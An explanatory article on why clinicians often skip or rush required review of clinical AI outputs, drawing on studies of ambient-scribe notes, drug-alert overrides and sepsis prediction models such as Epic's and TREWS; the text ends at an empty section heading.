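# Why required physician review of clinical AI gets skipped, and what that does to the rules that require it

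## What a required review step asks of a clinician

Hospitals, regulators and legislatures often allow artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine on the condition that a clinician checks its output before it affects a patient. The software may warn about a drug combination, estimate the risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), draft a reply to a patient's question or write up a consultation. A physician, nurse or other clinician should then read the result, compare it with the facts about the patient, and accept, correct or reject it. A common name for this arrangement is "clinician in the loop".

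The check takes time, and clinicians have to fit it in while seeing a full list of patients and using software that already requires a lot of clicking. They often skip the check, click through it, or do it too fast to catch a mistake. The clinic then meets the rule on paper without a real check having taken place.

### From output to signature

Most of this happens inside the electronic health record (EHR), the software in which clinicians read charts, write notes, place orders and answer messages. Some AI outputs appear there as clinical decision support, meaning advice or warnings about a particular patient. An interruptive alert is a pop-up that stops work in the record until the clinician responds. For example, a physician who orders a painkiller for someone on a blood thinner sees a warning about bleeding and has to cancel the order or dismiss the warning, sometimes after picking a reason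 from a menu. Dismissing an alert and continuing with the original plan is called an override. A risk score is a less intrusive output, a number beside the patient's name that changes as new results come in and may trigger an alert above some threshold.

Other outputs are drafts. A language model drafts a reply to a patient's message, and the clinician can send it, rewrite it or start again. An ambient scribe drafts the clinical note from the audio of a consultation, and the clinician edits and signs it. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 studies of such documentation tools, reports one comparison in which the first draft for a 15-minute encounter appeared in about a minute.

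A clinician should review an AI output, meaning read and check it, before signing off. The sign-off is a signature, click or acknowledgement, stored in the EHR, by which the clinician accepts responsibility for the output. Clinicians can usually sign off without having read the text. A nominal review is a sign-off given after too little reading or checking to catch an error.

Fully reviewing even a single number can take a fair amount of work. When software flags a patient as likely to deteriorate, clinicians often have to check the underlying data, acknowledge the alert and record whether they agree (Modi, 2026, *When AI Becomes Extra Work*). They have to do this even when they have already formed a clear view of the patient.

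After a review, the EHR typically holds the final text or order, the signer's name, the time, and a log of actions. The logs are very detailed. Epic, a large EHR vendor, sorts every character of a note into one of 12 categories by origin. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste* uses these categories to separate typed or dictated text from pasted and templated text. Epic's reporting tool, Signal, measures how many seconds a physician takes to complete a message after opening it, a measure used in *Higher electronic health record burden among women physicians in academic ambulatory medicine*. The logs of 19 emergency physicians in *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow* contained 147 different actions, with names like "Report with patient data viewed".

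A "viewed" entry in a log only means that the output appeared on a screen. The log can rule out a careful reading if a page of text was open for only three seconds, and an edit is decent evidence that someone read at least the sentence they changed. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that clinicians edited most AI-assisted notes before signing, so it would be wrong to assume that sign-offs usually involve no review. Still, none of these log entries can establish that the clinician compared the output with the patient's facts.

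Institutions require the step partly because the outputs contain errors. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a pilot study of 356 AI-drafted notes, found accidental omissions in 18% and invented content in 11.5%, though only about 2% of the notes had a potentially dangerous omission and 2.5% a potentially dangerous invention. Human review can remove many errors. O'Kane and colleagues cite a study of dictated notes in which it cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, although professional transcriptionists did part of that work. The step also assigns responsibility, since a named, licensed person has accepted the output. It also lets a hospital deploy a system it knows to be fallible, because the hospital expects somebody to catch the mistakes. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend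 that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. According to Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, this approach aims to offer safety while letting new systems into use faster.

### Four outcomes behind one sign-off

A hospital that wants to know whether clinicians review AI outputs will tend to count sign-offs, because the EHR stores them. The rule's authors have in mind a clinician who reads the output, checks it, and corrects whatever is wrong. The same count can also contain any mixture of these four outcomes:

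- **Never opened.** The clinician signs without bringing the output up on the screen. A physician at the end of the day selects fifteen draft notes in a list and signs them together. One of them names the wrong knee, and she has never seen it.
- **Acknowledged unread.** The output appears, and the clinician clicks it away or accepts it without reading. A physician renewing a blood-pressure drug dismisses the ninth pop-up of the morning in under a second, and this one concerned the patient's failing kidneys. Alert fatigue, the decline in attention to alerts that follows from seeing many, most of them unhelpful, produces a lot of this. Sanghavi, Ngai and Bernard, in *Promoting Wellbeing by Creating Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, a conference abstract from a Texas children's hospital system, cite earlier work for the estimate that US clinicians override over 80% of medication pop-ups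 without interacting with them.
- **Read, error missed.** The clinician reads the output and a mistake gets past anyway. A draft note lists a penicillin allergy as "none known"; the physician reads the line, finds it plausible and signs, with the allergy recorded elsewhere in the chart. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information contradicts it. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on health care quality, associates it particularly with time pressure and high workload.
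- **Read and reasonably overridden.** The clinician reads the output, disagrees for good reasons and goes on with the original plan. In Toro-Tobon's example, an endocrinologist examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious of cancer. If her judgement is sound, overriding the tool spares the patient an unnecessary biopsy.

Even close study of a signed note may not show whether the physician reviewed the draft behind it. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an AI draft that listed a splint and a dressing that no one had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from the draft removed the false entry, and the least experienced one left it in. The signed note looks the same whether that physician read the entry and believed it or never read it.

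The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Fewer and better alerts might help when clinicians acknowledge alerts without reading them. They do much less for a physician who reads attentively and is still persuaded by a fluently written mistake. Reasonable overrides need no remedy, but a hospital that tries to lower its override rate will discourage them along with careless ones. Modi reports that in some organizations clinicians feel they must explain themselves more when they ignore the AI than when they follow it. Where that is so, disagreeing takes longer than agreeing, which gives a tired clinician a reason to agree.

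### The arithmetic of review time

The review time that a rule demands per day is the number of outputs multiplied by the minutes each one takes. With several kinds of output, the products add up:

R = n₁m₁ + n₂m₂ + …

Here n is the number of outputs of one kind per day, and m is the minutes needed to review one of them properly. The clinician can finish every review during working hours only if the total review time R is no larger than the slack S, the minutes that appointments and other duties leave free.

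A hypothetical physician who has 20 visits a day and uses an ambient scribe would spend 90 minutes a day editing draft notes if each took 4.5 minutes. The 4.5-minute figure is somewhat doubtful. It is a mean from simulated consultations, reported by O'Kane and colleagues, who cite two 2025 studies together: a case report on simulation testing by Biro and co-workers, and an Australian comparison of scribes by Foo and co-workers. The figure probably comes from Biro's group, because in what appears to be the journal version of the Australian comparison, *A comparative analysis of AI scribes versus human documentation* (Foo, Tan and colleagues, 2026), raters scored the AI notes exactly as the software produced them, so there was no editing to time.

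Editing takes much less time in other settings. *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care*, a study of orthopedic office visits, found that physicians needed 55 seconds to edit an AI note, compared with 81 seconds to write one themselves. At that rate, editing notes for 20 visits would take about 18 minutes. Counting all 90 minutes as extra work is also questionable, because a draft replaces some writing. The fair figure for drafts is editing time minus the writing time saved, which may be near zero. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026), a small randomized trial with simulated records, found no significant difference in time between editing AI drafts and writing from scratch. Alerts and risk scores are more likely to add work, because there is often no earlier task for them to replace.

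American figures suggest that many physicians have no slack even before the first AI output arrives. The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed nearly 18,000 physicians about 2024. *Doctors work fewer hours, but the EHR still follows them home* (Berg, 2025) reports a 57.8-hour week, down from 59 hours the year before, with 27.2 hours spent on direct patient care. Some 22.5% of physicians spent more than eight hours a week on the EHR outside normal working hours, up from 20.9%. The AMA's survey for 2025 dropped hours from its main indicators, but physicians still named ineffective EHR systems and excessive administrative tasks among their sources of stress (Berg, 2026, *Physician burnout rate continues to decline, falling to nearly 42%*).

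Software logs show the same pattern. The 3,232 clinicians in *Association Between Conversational Multitasking and Clinician Work Behaviors*, a cohort study from one large US health system, spent a median of 307 minutes a day in the EHR and switched between patients' records 107 times. The emergency physicians in *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow* did a median of 1.3 hours of EHR work after their shifts. An AMA analysis of more than 200,000 physicians, summarized in Becker's ASC's *Specialties that spend the most, least time on EHRs*, found 5.8 hours of EHR work for every eight hours of patient care, and 7.3 hours in primary care.

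The number of outputs is probably growing too. Physicians reported an average of 2.3 uses of AI each in 2026, up from 1.1 in 2023, according to the AMA's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*. Some of these uses, such as summarizing research, which is among the most common, don't involve a sign-off, so review work has likely grown less than use.

When R exceeds S, the clinician can stay late, see fewer patients, stop using the tool if it is optional, or spend less time on each output. *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology* found that the need to review and edit put some clinicians off using the scribe. But time per output is the only thing a clinician can cut in the middle of a clinic without asking anyone. If the physician with 20 notes has 15 free minutes, that allows 45 seconds per note. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*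 estimated 3.1 hours of reading for 248 AI-drafted notes, which is also 45 seconds each. The physician could read every note once at ordinary speed, but would have no time to look anything up or make corrections.

Leaving review until the evening gives clinicians time to do it but makes the check less reliable. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025), a separate study from the case report, found errors in 31 of 44 draft notes from simulated visits. Of the 127 errors, 88 were omissions. To notice an omission, the clinician has to remember what the patient said, and Biro and colleagues point out that this gets harder after seeing several more patients.

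### Who sets the rule and who sets the schedule

A regulator can require or recommend review as a condition of using a product, but it generally doesn't control how long appointments last. Inside a hospital, a safety or AI committee may write the review policy while clinic managers decide how many patients to schedule per session. Those managers usually have targets for throughput, the number of patients or tasks a clinician or clinic completes in a given time. An employed physician often controls neither the policy nor the schedule. A physician who owns a practice can lengthen appointments but loses income by doing so.

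The case for buying the software can make this worse. According to Modi, organizations often justify AI investments by the higher throughput and lower costs they expect, and when the organization keeps those gains without visibly easing staffing or workload, the interests of leaders and frontline clinicians diverge. Clinicians could use the time a scribe saves to review its notes, or the clinic could fill it with another appointment. O'Kane and colleagues say it is not yet known whether saved time will lead to shorter appointments and more patients. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarizes the argument of the legal scholar Nicholson Price, who expects the least room for careful oversight in poorly funded settings, where care is most rushed.

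Managers can protect time for desk work. The clinics in *Surprisingly Helpful* reserved slots in the schedule for physicians to answer messages. Full-time physicians completed an estimated 12.6 fewer visits each per month than expected, though the uncertainty range includes no loss, and after-hours EHR time did not change. If a committee adds a review step without reserving time for it, clinicians have to find the time themselves.

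## Drug warnings that ask for a reason

For more than twenty years, hospitals have required clinicians to respond to software warnings, mostly when ordering drugs. Because ordering systems log each warning and response, drug alerts are the oldest large-scale test of whether requiring people to acknowledge a warning gets them to read it.

### One order, from pop-up to override

In 2015 King Saud University Medical City in Riyadh, which has two hospitals and 1,100 beds, replaced handwritten prescriptions with computerized ordering. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, describe its alerts in enough detail to follow one through:

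1. A physician orders a drug.
2. The software compares the order with the patient's record and medication lists. If a rule matches, a pop-up interrupts the order.
3. The physician can cancel the order, change it or override the alert.
4. To override, the physician has to pick a reason from a drop-down menu. A prompt then asks for an explanation in free text.
5. The order goes through unchanged.

One prescription can set off several of these warnings. A 9 mg dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, has to be made up from tablets of different strengths, which the system may treat as duplicates. On the wards, clinicians got 323 alerts for every 100 drugs they ordered.

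Most drug alerts come from fixed rules rather than AI. An allergy alert, for example, typically fires because the drug, its class or a related group is in the patient's allergy list. The same order for the same patient produces the same warning each time, so physicians learn which warnings to expect. It is harder to learn what to expect from a model. A physician who dismisses a drug alert unread also goes ahead with her own order, whereas signing an AI draft unread puts the software's text into the chart. Override rates therefore can't predict how often clinicians will miss errors in AI drafts.

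Evidence about the acknowledgement itself should carry over better to clinical AI. When software requires an answer it can't check, what busy people click probably depends more on their workload and on how often the warnings are useful than on how the software produced them. The evidence applies most closely to AI outputs that are also warnings, such as sepsis alerts or the red alerts in a Kenyan clinic network.

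### How often clinicians override, and how often they are right

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), an unreviewed preprint, pooled the available studies of drug-interaction alerts alone and found an override rate of 79.8% (95% confidence interval, 73.0% to 86.7%).

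Individual sites differ a lot. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) covers a year of allergy alerts at a 1,306-bed hospital in Alabama. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, which had already screened out many unimportant interaction warnings. The table compares both with the Riyadh figures.

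| Study | Alerts | Number of alerts | Override rate | Overrides that reviewers found appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masud and colleagues | Drug allergy, 2023 | 101,492 | 98.9% | Not assessed |
| Alsaidan and colleagues | All drug alerts, 2015–2017 | 4,446,730 | 95.2% | 79.5% of 307 |
| *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* | Drug interactions, 2009–2011 | 24,849 | 60% | 68.2% of 496 |

Clinicians in Alabama overrode alerts about potentially life-threatening recorded reactions, such as anaphylaxis, almost as often as other alerts (98.5% versus 98.9%).

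Many of these overrides were reasonable, often because the alert was irrelevant to the patient. Across the studies covered by Poly and colleagues, reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. The range was 63.4% to 100% for allergy alerts and 0% to 95% for interaction alerts. Some of that variation must come from the criteria, since each research team developed its own. Reviewers within a team generally agreed with one another.

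The Riyadh figure of 79.5% also needs care, because the two pharmacists who reviewed the overrides looked at similar numbers of most alert types, although duplicate-drug warnings made up four-fifths of all alerts. Weighting each type by how often clinicians overrode it gives roughly 87%. That estimate depends heavily on 37 duplicate-drug alerts, but if it is about right, physicians were usually justified and still made more than half a million unjustified overrides in two and a half years. Overrides of allergy alerts were the least often appropriate, at 23 of 37 for one type and 16 of 37 for the other.

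The Harvard sample is probably biased in the opposite direction, because the researchers drew it from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates. Of the 158 unjustified overrides in that sample, 34 exposed patients to a higher risk of serotonin syndrome, a drug reaction that can be fatal, and 26 to a higher risk of heart damage.

Even an appropriate override is weak evidence that anyone read the alert, because a physician who dismisses every alert will be right whenever the alert is wrong. In Alabama, 70% of the allergy alerts concerned a drug that the patient had already received, and only 9.7% involved an exact match between the drug and the recorded allergen. A clinician could have dismissed the allergy alerts without reading them and often been right.

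### What clinicians enter as the reason

Most of the reasons recorded in Riyadh don't help separate a considered override from a reflexive one, as a required reason ought to. Physicians chose the menu option "No Overridden Reason Selected" for 37.7% of overrides. For another 43.3% they chose "Physician Approved Override", which only records that the physician overrode the warning. They used the free-text box for 13,461 overrides, fewer than one in 200. Alsaidan and colleagues classed 68% of these entries as nonsense, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". A few were informative, such as a note that a patient was struggling with refills that fell due on different dates.

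The reasons clinicians chose from the Alabama menu looked more respectable. They picked "Interaction noted, will take precautions" for 42.8% of overrides and "Chart Review: No action" for 29.1%. But physicians there told the researchers informally that they often anticipate a false alert and select a meaningless reason, such as the system's default. Masud and colleagues therefore don't treat the recorded reason as proof of a conscious decision.

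"Will monitor" is among the most common reasons in the studies that Poly and colleagues collected. It can be a good reason, since some risky drug combinations are safe with regular blood tests. But it only states an intention, and the entry can't show whether anyone ordered the tests. O'Sullivan and colleagues also found that it gave little insight into alert fatigue.

Free-text comments can help a hospital find out what is wrong with an alert when clinicians have something they want to say. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examines a blood-pressure alert for patients with chronic kidney disease, which clinicians overrode 742 of the 1,243 times it fired. They left 98 comments. Some clinicians disagreed with the recommendation, some explained that the patient couldn't tolerate the drug, and others thought the decision belonged to another physician or complained that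 the alert disrupted their work. Comments are much less useful for checking whether clinicians read the alert, because most firings drew no comment.

### A warning that clinicians could not click away

If clinicians dismiss warnings too easily, a hospital can use a hard stop, an alert that the user can't dismiss without changing the order or getting outside approval. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania published a randomized trial of a nearly hard stop in 2010. Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe the trial in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*.

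The alert concerned warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in people who take warfarin. In a Penn Medicine release, Strom called this interaction one of the very few between drugs that research has shown to matter.

The trial's analysis included 1,971 clinicians at two hospitals, nearly all of them resident physicians. The researchers randomly assigned 985 to the new alert and 986 to existing practice, in which a pharmacist phoned the prescriber about the risk. In the alert group, a pop-up blocked the order and described the combination as "completely prohibited" except when the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. Clinicians could get around the block by phoning the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was for preventing Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weak immune systems. They entered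 that reason for only seven alerts.

The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians in the alert group responded as desired to 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%). Those in the control group did so after 20 of the 148 orders (13.5%) that would have triggered the alert. After adjustment, the odds of reordering were 88% lower with the alert (odds ratio 0.12, 95% confidence interval 0.045 to 0.33). The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, though the two groups still differed at the end.

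The university's ethics board had initially doubted whether it was ethical to withhold such an obviously useful alert from the control group. It allowed the trial on condition that the researchers check for harm every month. They found four patients in the alert group whose treatment had gone wrong:

- One got the antibiotic three days late.
- One, who was critically ill, never got the preventive course of the antibiotic that he or she needed.
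- One got warfarin a day late.
- One got warfarin three days late.

The board stopped the trial in February 2007, about six months after it began. The patients' records showed no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused, so the board acted on the risk of harm. Still, the alerts in that group had involved only 52 patients, so the four with delays were about one in 13.

The trial doesn't settle whether the alert did more harm than good, because it measured reordering, not bleeding. Strom and Schinnar say that someone would have to review the records of patients who received both drugs to find out what the alert might have prevented. The trial does show that even a well-chosen warning has exceptions. Some patients, including some with HIV, need both drugs, and about 300 patients a year at the two hospitals were still receiving the combination when the results came out. By then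 the hospitals were relying on calls from pharmacists.

A hospital that prevents staff from skipping the review of an AI output would face a similar problem. When the software is wrong, each block delays correct treatment until someone with the authority to lift it has time to review it. Most AI warnings will also have a weaker basis than this drug warning did.

### Fewer alerts, and machine learning to choose them

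Most later work has tried to make alerts worth reading. The American Medical Informatics Association's *Best Practices for Reducing Unnecessary Medication Alerts* (2025) recommends that hospitals limit interaction alerts to severe risks and track override rates. A randomized trial in nine intensive care units supports limiting the alerts. When the software showed only high-risk interaction alerts, patients received 12% fewer high-risk drug combinations, according to AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs* (2024), a summary from an association of nurse leaders. That result is more persuasive than a fall in override rates, because a hospital can lower the rate by deleting the alerts that clinicians ignore.

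Masud and colleagues estimate that a hospital could safely suppress 52% to 70% of allergy alerts because the patient had already taken the drug. But they acknowledge that their clinicians may override most alerts automatically. If so, an earlier dose shows that someone dismissed a warning, not necessarily that anyone checked how the patient did afterwards.

The same factor appears in responses to a targeted alert for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 of these alerts between 2020 and 2024, according to *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*. They overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken such painkillers before, but only about 4%, as inferred from the remaining figures, for patients who had not.

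Acceptance also varied with who received the alert. Emergency clinicians accepted 72 of 75 alerts, compared with 485 of 1,008 in family and internal medicine. Emergency patients may more often have been new to the drug, so the type of clinician may not explain the whole gap. Sending alerts to pharmacists may help where they have time to phone the prescriber, but pharmacists also habitually override poorly targeted warnings.

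It is still unclear how much any of this helps patients. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) found only eight suitable studies, with 43,413 patients. Interaction alerts modestly changed prescribing (odds ratio 2.08) but did not significantly reduce the harms they targeted (odds ratio 0.86, confidence interval 0.56 to 1.34). That interval is wide enough that a worthwhile benefit remains possible.

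Machine learning can help decide which warnings to show. Some of the most impressive results come from Sheba Medical Center in Israel, which uses a commercial system called MedAware. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* reports that MedAware produced nearly 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older rules and led to over eight times as many prescribing changes. If the second figure is a rate per alert, the total number of changes fell by more than 90%, which would be a much less attractive result. At two Boston hospitals, the existing rules would not have produced 68.2% of MedAware's 10,668 alerts, so adding MedAware to those rules would have increased the number of warnings.

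Other recent tests leave gaps in the evidence. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, studied a machine-learning system called MedGuard without a comparison group, and some of them worked for its vendor. Liang and 72 co-authors (2025) ran a randomized pilot of a system called SmartAlert across 9,270 admissions, but its alerts discourage repeat blood counts. A missed drug warning can do much more harm than the unnecessary blood test that results from a missed SmartAlert warning.

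A filter trained on past overrides will learn from careless clicks as well as considered ones. Clinicians never see the warnings it suppresses, so no one signs off on the decision to suppress them. A hospital would have to sample the suppressed warnings and check them against patients' charts to find out which ones the filter should have shown.

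## Sepsis predictions that need a clinician's response

Unlike a drug alert, a sepsis alert can appear at any time, often about a patient the clinician isn't looking at, and clicking on it does nothing for that patient. Someone has to review the chart, usually examine the patient, and start treatment if the alert is right.

### From record data to an alert

One of the most widely used tools is the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic released in 2018. Every 15 minutes it gives each patient in the emergency department or on the wards a score from 0 to 100. The first version used logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

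p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

The x's are facts from the record, such as a temperature or a lab result, and the b's are weights learned from past patients. The second version, released in November 2022, combines many small decision trees. Its inputs include age, diagnoses, lab values, vital signs, nursing assessments, medications and procedures, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. The hospital picks the threshold for an alert. A lower threshold catches more patients with sepsis but also produces more false alarms.

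An alert helps only if it leads to earlier treatment, mainly antibiotics and fluids. The same paper cites earlier studies in which each hour of delay went with a 4% increase in mortality. The time an alert can save is roughly

G = L − E

where L is how many hours the alert comes before clinicians would have recognized sepsis unaided, and E is the time to evaluation, the hours between the alert and somebody's assessment of the patient. If E is larger than L, the alert saves no time.

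The lead time L, between a correct alert and clinicians' own recognition of sepsis, can be short. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) measured it for the second version of Epic's model at four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They treated sepsis as recognized when clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Among patients whom the model correctly flagged, the median lead was 7.1 hours at the University of Michigan but only 1.4 hours at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. At Emory, a clinician who took two hours to respond to a typical correct alert would have gained nothing from it.

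### Epic's model and the cost of false alarms

The best-known test of the first version covered 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported an area under the curve of 0.63, meaning that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a 63% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 50%.

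Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that, at the threshold the hospital was using, the model triggered alerts on 18% of hospitalized patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one true case. Among patients with sepsis, just 7% were identified by the model and missed by a clinician, so the model added little to what clinicians noticed themselves.

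Epic had reported much better accuracy, partly because it and the researchers defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external tests of the first version with areas under the curve from 0.47 to 0.83.

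A model can also learn from what clinicians do. The first version of Epic's model used antibiotic orders as an input, and a clinician who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) cites an evaluation in which the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. The figure fell to 63% when the model used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% with only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. These percentages are probably areas under the curve, in which case the last is close to chance. When an alert is based on a clinician's own orders, she already has the suspicion she is supposed to review, so she loses little by dismissing the alert unread. If that becomes a habit, she may miss a later alert about a patient she hasn't thought about.

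The second version is better. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version on the same patients. Based on the published figures, at that threshold the second version would flag about 19% of encounters at Michigan, the weakest site, or roughly 50 patients a day. If each evaluation took ten minutes, the hospital would need more than eight hours of staff time a day, even if each patient was evaluated only once.

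The score updates every 15 minutes, so one patient can trigger many alerts. Wong and colleagues estimate that a hospital would have to manage or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that starts within the next 12 hours, if each high score counts as a separate alert. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours cuts the number substantially but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate. The model also can't give reliable scores in the first hour of a visit without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour and had no blood count, so the researchers left them out of the accuracy figures.

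By August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, according to Epic. More than 100 organizations were still using the first.

### TREWS and the recorded evaluation

Johns Hopkins introduced its Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) at five hospitals between 2018 and 2019. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, an interview study at a 285-bed community hospital, describes the older system there, a pop-up that appeared whenever a patient met a fixed set of criteria. TREWS instead puts an icon in the patient list and lets clinicians carry on working. Clicking the icon opens a page with the factors behind the alert, the estimated risk and the status of sepsis treatments. The clinician then confirms or dismisses the alert by entering whether she believes the patient has sepsis. Nurses can screen an alert first and pass it on.

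The table compares TREWS with Epic's model at Michigan. The patients, the definitions of sepsis and the rules for when an alert counts as early enough all differ, so only large gaps in the results mean much.

| | Epic, first version, Michigan | Epic, second version, Michigan | TREWS, five hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 7% | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| Encounters flagged | 18% | About 19% | 6.7% |
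| Sepsis cases flagged | 33% | 60% (set by the researchers) | 82% |
| Flagged encounters with sepsis | 12% | 13% | About 25% |

TREWS flagged 31,591 encounters up to March 2020. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 53% of them within an hour, 73% within three hours and 89% eventually. The Johns Hopkins team took its three-hour limit for a timely evaluation from treatment guidelines.

The clinicians' answers suggest that the 89% response rate mostly reflects real review. Clinicians confirmed 71% of the evaluated alerts on patients who met the team's criteria for sepsis, and about 25% of those on other patients. If they had been clicking without looking, the two rates would have been about the same. The comparison is somewhat circular, because the criteria depended partly on treatment orders, and a clinician who confirms an alert is more likely to place those orders. Even so, the difference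 is much better evidence of review than the override reasons in drug alerts.

Clinicians also dismissed alerts on about 2,200 patients who met the criteria for sepsis. Some of these dismissals may have been correct at the time, since clinicians were judging whether the patient had sepsis at that moment and the alert may come before it develops. Others probably reflect workload. After 3 p.m. and overnight, clinicians were more likely to dismiss alerts on patients with sepsis, and the researchers suggest that on busy shifts dismissing an alert may seem faster than evaluating the patient and completing the documentation. Clinicians were also less likely to enter a timely evaluation when their unit had received many alerts in the previous 24 hours.

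Time to evaluation is useful because a hospital can calculate it from its logs for every alert. But a careless dismissal after one minute scores better than a forty-minute bedside examination. The measure also misses clinicians who see the icon, examine the patient and start treatment without opening the page, which TREWS allows. A hospital that sets a target for time to evaluation should also track the time to antibiotics and how many patients whose alerts were dismissed turn out to have sepsis.

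### Whether prompt confirmation saved lives

*Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, reports a Johns Hopkins analysis of TREWS in 6,877 patients with sepsis. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than among the others (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%. These figures imply adjusted death rates of roughly 14% with confirmation within three hours and 18% without it.

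Nobody assigned patients to quick or slow responses in this work, although Mirugwe calls it a trial. Patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed promptly may therefore have differed from the rest in ways that affect survival. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* suggests that late responses may have come from smaller or overwhelmed teams, whose patients might have done worse even without an alert. Timely evaluations were less common when alert volume was high, which makes this more plausible, but they were not significantly linked to the number of recent admissions to the unit.

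Diagnosis was probably also easier in the confirmed group. Clinicians dismissed more alerts for sepsis patients who lacked the typical symptoms or were severely ill in general, and severely ill patients are more likely to die no matter how quickly anyone responds. A clinician who was already about to order antibiotics could also confirm the alert immediately, and the quick confirmation would then reflect good care that the alert did not influence.

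The researchers adjusted the mortality comparison for how patients presented and how ill they were. Their companion analysis of clinicians' responses adjusted for more factors, including age, chronic illness, symptoms, competing diagnoses, the shift, recent alerts and admissions on the unit, and the clinician's experience with TREWS. It did not adjust for staffing levels or whether the clinician already suspected sepsis. Roy Adams, one of the researchers, told Freethink that the team had tried to control for as many factors as possible.

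Among 3,775 patients with sepsis who had no antibiotic order before the alert, timely confirmation was associated with a first antibiotic order 1.85 hours earlier. If each hour of delay raises mortality by 4%, that would lower mortality by about 7%, well short of the 18.7% difference. This estimate is rough because the two analyses didn't cover the same patients, confirmation may speed up other treatments too, and the 4% figure is observational. Still, it suggests that a good part of the difference in mortality came from the patients and their care teams rather than from the alert.

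A randomized trial avoids this problem by comparing everyone assigned to the alert with everyone who wasn't, however quickly clinicians responded. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, describes one such trial in Thailand. With a machine-learning alert, 68% of emergency patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under usual care. At three hours the difference was about 5.5 percentage points. The trial is better evidence that an alert can speed up treatment, though it comes from a single center and the gain is modest.

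Only three of the 11 studies in that review measured real-world outcomes and not just accuracy, and one of them was the TREWS study. The 2026 evaluation of Epic's second version didn't measure effects on mortality either, so it's still unclear whether better predictions have led to better care at the hospitals that switched.

Johns Hopkins has since licensed TREWS to Bayesian Health, a company whose founders include Suchi Saria, one of the researchers. The agreement entitles Saria, the university and another researcher to part of the revenue, which is another reason to want an independent trial.

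### Letting nurses look first

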